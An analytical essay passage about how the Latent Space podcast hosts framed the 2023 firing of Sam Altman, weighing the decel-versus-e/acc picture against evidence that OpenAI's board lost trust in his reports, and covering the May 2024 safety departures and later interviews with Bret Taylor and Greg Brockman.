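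He did explain why he had left out the "talent war". Researchers train models and prepare data, he said, so it was better to watch the visible results of their work. This was a strange conclusion so soon after November, when OpenAI's employees had helped reverse the board's decision by threatening to leave. Counting chips or datasets would not have shown that they had this power.

He left out open-source AI because he saw no fight over it. "There's no opposing side apart from regulators", he said, and engineers were "all universally in favor". He was roughly right about the engineers in his audience, but wrong that only regulators were opposed. Others had a serious argument against open-source AI. OpenAI had argued for years that safety justified keeping its research closed, and many safety researchers opposed releasing powerful models that nobody could later recall.

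Elsewhere in the episode, swyx said that a ruling against OpenAI in the *New York Times* case "would seriously stall the progress of AI", and that this would be bad for humanity. He also wanted writers to be paid fairly, and saw no easy solution. So he considered delay harmful, at least when copyright was the cause, but this is weak evidence of what he thought of OpenAI's board.

### Decels and e/accs

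Swyx said he got the idea for the format of the Four Wars from mock Wikipedia entries that people had made "during the Sam Altman leadership battle". For each war, he made a mock version of the box that Wikipedia puts beside an article on a battle, with the belligerents in opposing columns. He edited the code of a real Wikipedia page in his browser and took a screenshot.

Those entries sorted people into decels and e/accs. "Decel", short for "decelerationist", is a mocking name for someone who wants AI development to go slower. An e/acc, or "effective accelerationist", wants the opposite. (A machine transcript of the episode turns them into "D-cells" and "EX".)

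swyx liked the entries because they were concise and listed the key players, and he found it fun to think about who was on which side. He didn't say that the sorting was accurate, or where he would have put Altman or the directors.

The format works poorly for companies that could belong on either side. swyx had put Twitter in one column of the data war, then decided on air that it might belong in the other, or in both. Fanelli said Twitter's owner, Elon Musk, was on "the side of chaos".

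### Why the board fired Altman

Some evidence supports the decel picture. Helen Toner had worked at Open Philanthropy, a major funder of AI safety research, and in October 2023 she published a paper that praised the safety practices of Anthropic, OpenAI's rival. Emmett Shear, the board's choice for interim chief executive, had said in September 2023 that he wanted AI development to slow down a lot. During the crisis, Toner reportedly told OpenAI's executives that destroying the company could be consistent with its mission.

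But the day after his appointment, Shear also wrote that the board had not removed Altman over any specific disagreement about safety. He added that he wouldn't have taken the job without the board's support for selling OpenAI's models. Altman doesn't fit the e/acc label well either. Six months earlier he had signed a public statement that AI might cause human extinction, and Latent Space had just credited his company with releasing AI gradually on principle.

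Outsiders had little information at the time. The technology newsletter Platformer, in *OpenAI's alignment problem*, described "fundamental tensions" inside OpenAI over the pace of development and Altman's many commitments, but still found the reason for the firing as confusing as it had been on the first day.

In a podcast interview in May 2024, Toner said that Altman had withheld information from the board, misrepresented what was happening at the company and in some cases lied outright. She said the directors learned of ChatGPT's release on Twitter, and that Altman had not told them he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund, although he presented himself as a director with no financial interest in the company. He had also repeatedly given them inaccurate information about OpenAI's few formal safety processes, so they could hardly judge whether those processes worked. After her October paper, she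 said, he lied to other directors to get her off the board.

One of these safety complaints concerned enhancements to GPT-4. According to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, which summarizes an excerpt from a book by the *Wall Street Journal* reporter Keach Hagey, Altman told the board in the winter of 2022 that a joint safety committee with Microsoft had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements. Toner later learned that it had approved only one.

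This complaint concerns both safety and honesty, so the two are easy to confuse. A director who wanted AGI as soon as possible could still object to a false report of a safety review. OpenAI's directors had particular reason to object, because their duty was to the mission and they largely depended on Altman to tell them whether the company was following it. The Startup Fund, however, had no direct connection with safety.

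Hagey also told the podcast network TWiT that there had been "a year-long power struggle about who should be on the board", in which Altman often rejected candidates and put forward his friends. That helps to explain why three seats were empty in November 2023, when four votes were enough to fire him.

Ilya Sutskever's complaints were mostly about management rather than the pace of AI development. Before the firing, he sent the outside directors a 52-page memo that accused Altman of a consistent pattern of lying and of turning his executives against one another. Much of the material came from Mira Murati. Sutskever admitted that he had not checked some of it with the people it concerned when he was deposed in October 2025 for Musk v. Altman, the lawsuit in which Elon Musk accused OpenAI of betraying its nonprofit purpose. That weakens the memo as proof of any single incident, but it is still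 strong evidence of what concerned Sutskever.

Altman's side has reasonable answers to some of this. As far as is known, he failed to mention ChatGPT's launch and the fund but did not lie about them. OpenAI's chairman, Bret Taylor, recalled on Latent Space's *The AI Architect* that it had released ChatGPT as a "research preview". Few people at OpenAI expected ChatGPT to become a huge product. OpenAI has also said that Altman's ownership of the fund was temporary and gave him no financial interest in it. Even someone who accepts all of Toner's examples could think that a reprimand and stricter reporting rules would have been enough. The reports about safety processes are harder to excuse, since the board needed accurate ones to do its job.

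In March 2024, the law firm WilmerHale finished the investigation that Altman had agreed to. According to OpenAI's summary, the firm concluded that the firing resulted from a breakdown of trust, not from concerns about product safety or the pace of development. It also found that the directors had acted within their discretion, but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". Altman then rejoined the board.

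Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter thezvi, summed this up as "finding no wrongdoing anywhere". His phrase is broader than OpenAI's wording, because an executive can behave badly without a board having to fire him. OpenAI never published the full report, so outsiders can't tell how the investigators dealt with the GPT-4 approvals.

The directors fired Altman chiefly because they no longer believed what he told them, so the decel and e/acc picture is wrong about the main dispute. Some directors cared a great deal about safety, and this probably made his inaccurate reports seem more serious, but no good evidence has emerged that the board fired him to slow OpenAI down.

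### The safety departures of May 2024

The picture may still have had consequences. On 14 May 2024 Sutskever announced he was leaving OpenAI, and Jan Leike, who led the "superalignment" team with him, resigned straight afterwards. The team worked on how to control AI systems much more capable than people, and OpenAI had promised the team 20% of its computing power. Fortune (2024) asked whether OpenAI's safety staff was "gradually being hollowed out". Days later OpenAI disbanded the team and moved its remaining members elsewhere.

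Platformer's *OpenAI loses its voice* connected this with the firing. It argued that people had "wrongly identified" safety work as the reason for Altman's removal and had widely disparaged that work as a result, so it was no great surprise that OpenAI gave safety a lower priority after his return.

This is plausible but hard to prove. Leike said he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about its core priorities "for quite some time", according to *Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike resign from OpenAI*, a forum post that collected his statements, so the disagreement may have begun before the firing. He wanted the company to put much more effort into preparing for its next generations of models. That is closer to the quarrel imagined in the mock Wikipedia entries than anything the board said in 2023.

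Moon (2024) still gave the mistaken explanation in *OpenAI’s chief scientist departs months after failed Altman ouster*, describing the attempt to remove Altman as being "over safety concerns".

The notes to Latent Space's new episode that week covered companion chatbots and GPT-4o, which OpenAI had announced a couple of days earlier. The model's voice demonstrations reminded the hosts of the film *Her*. Members of the Discord held a watch party.

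### What the hosts asked OpenAI's leaders

Neither swyx nor Fanelli appears to have said publicly why he thought the board fired Altman. They had a good opportunity to ask Taylor about the board's reasons on *The AI Architect*, an interview Latent Space released on 11 February 2025. Taylor had joined the board as part of the deal that brought Altman back, and about eight minutes of the episode covered the crisis.

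swyx opened the subject by mentioning "a bit of drama" and asking Taylor to "take us into the room". Taylor said he had learned of the firing on social media, like everyone else. On the Saturday he spoke to both Adam D'Angelo and Altman, and because each side trusted him he became an informal mediator. (Satya Nadella was mediating that weekend too.) Taylor owned no shares in OpenAI. He said he got involved because ChatGPT had inspired him to start his own company, and the idea that OpenAI might "dissolve in a weekend" bothered him.

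Taylor was careful to be fair to the old board. He said the aim of the talks was to reinstate Altman and to review what had happened, so that somebody would properly examine the directors' concerns, "because they obviously did have concerns going into it". He implied that they had handled the process badly, and said he had very much wanted to understand why they did it.

This gave swyx a clear opening to ask what Taylor had found out. Instead, swyx asked what principles Taylor follows in a crisis, whether Microsoft's offer to hire Altman's team was real, and how much Brian Armstrong, the head of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, had advised Altman. Taylor didn't know whether the Microsoft offer was real.

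swyx did offer a theory of motives, but it was about Microsoft. As he understood it, the company's best outcome was for OpenAI to survive, and its second best was to hire Altman, Brockman and whoever else would come. That matches how Microsoft behaved, since it helped with the negotiations while keeping a job open for Altman.

Taylor brought up safety unprompted. Fanelli had asked whether the board gets a notification when OpenAI achieves something new, and Taylor answered that many of its discussions are about research and what it means for humanity, "which is primarily safety". Later swyx listed some of OpenAI's top priorities as he had heard them, including having the best models, efficiency, and being first in areas such as video and voice. Taylor replied that everything came back to the mission, and that OpenAI had the best AGI safety team in the world. Neither host challenged the claim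 about the safety team, although OpenAI had disbanded its superalignment team nine months earlier.

The hosts also had access to Greg Brockman, who had quit on the day of the firing. In 2025, swyx interviewed him on stage at a conference for AI engineers in *#define AI Engineer* (Brockman, swyx and Huang, 2025). Later that year, Brockman was a guest on the Latent Space episode *Greg Brockman on OpenAI's Road to AGI*. Its 25 chapters cover subjects such as GPT-5's prices, coding agents and advice for founders, and none is about the crisis. Ben Thompson did raise "the drama of 2023" with Brockman in Stratechery's 2026 *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*.

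In 2024 Latent Space titled a post "What Ilya Saw". The title plays on a popular joke from the crisis, that Sutskever must have seen something terrifying in OpenAI's laboratory to turn against Altman.
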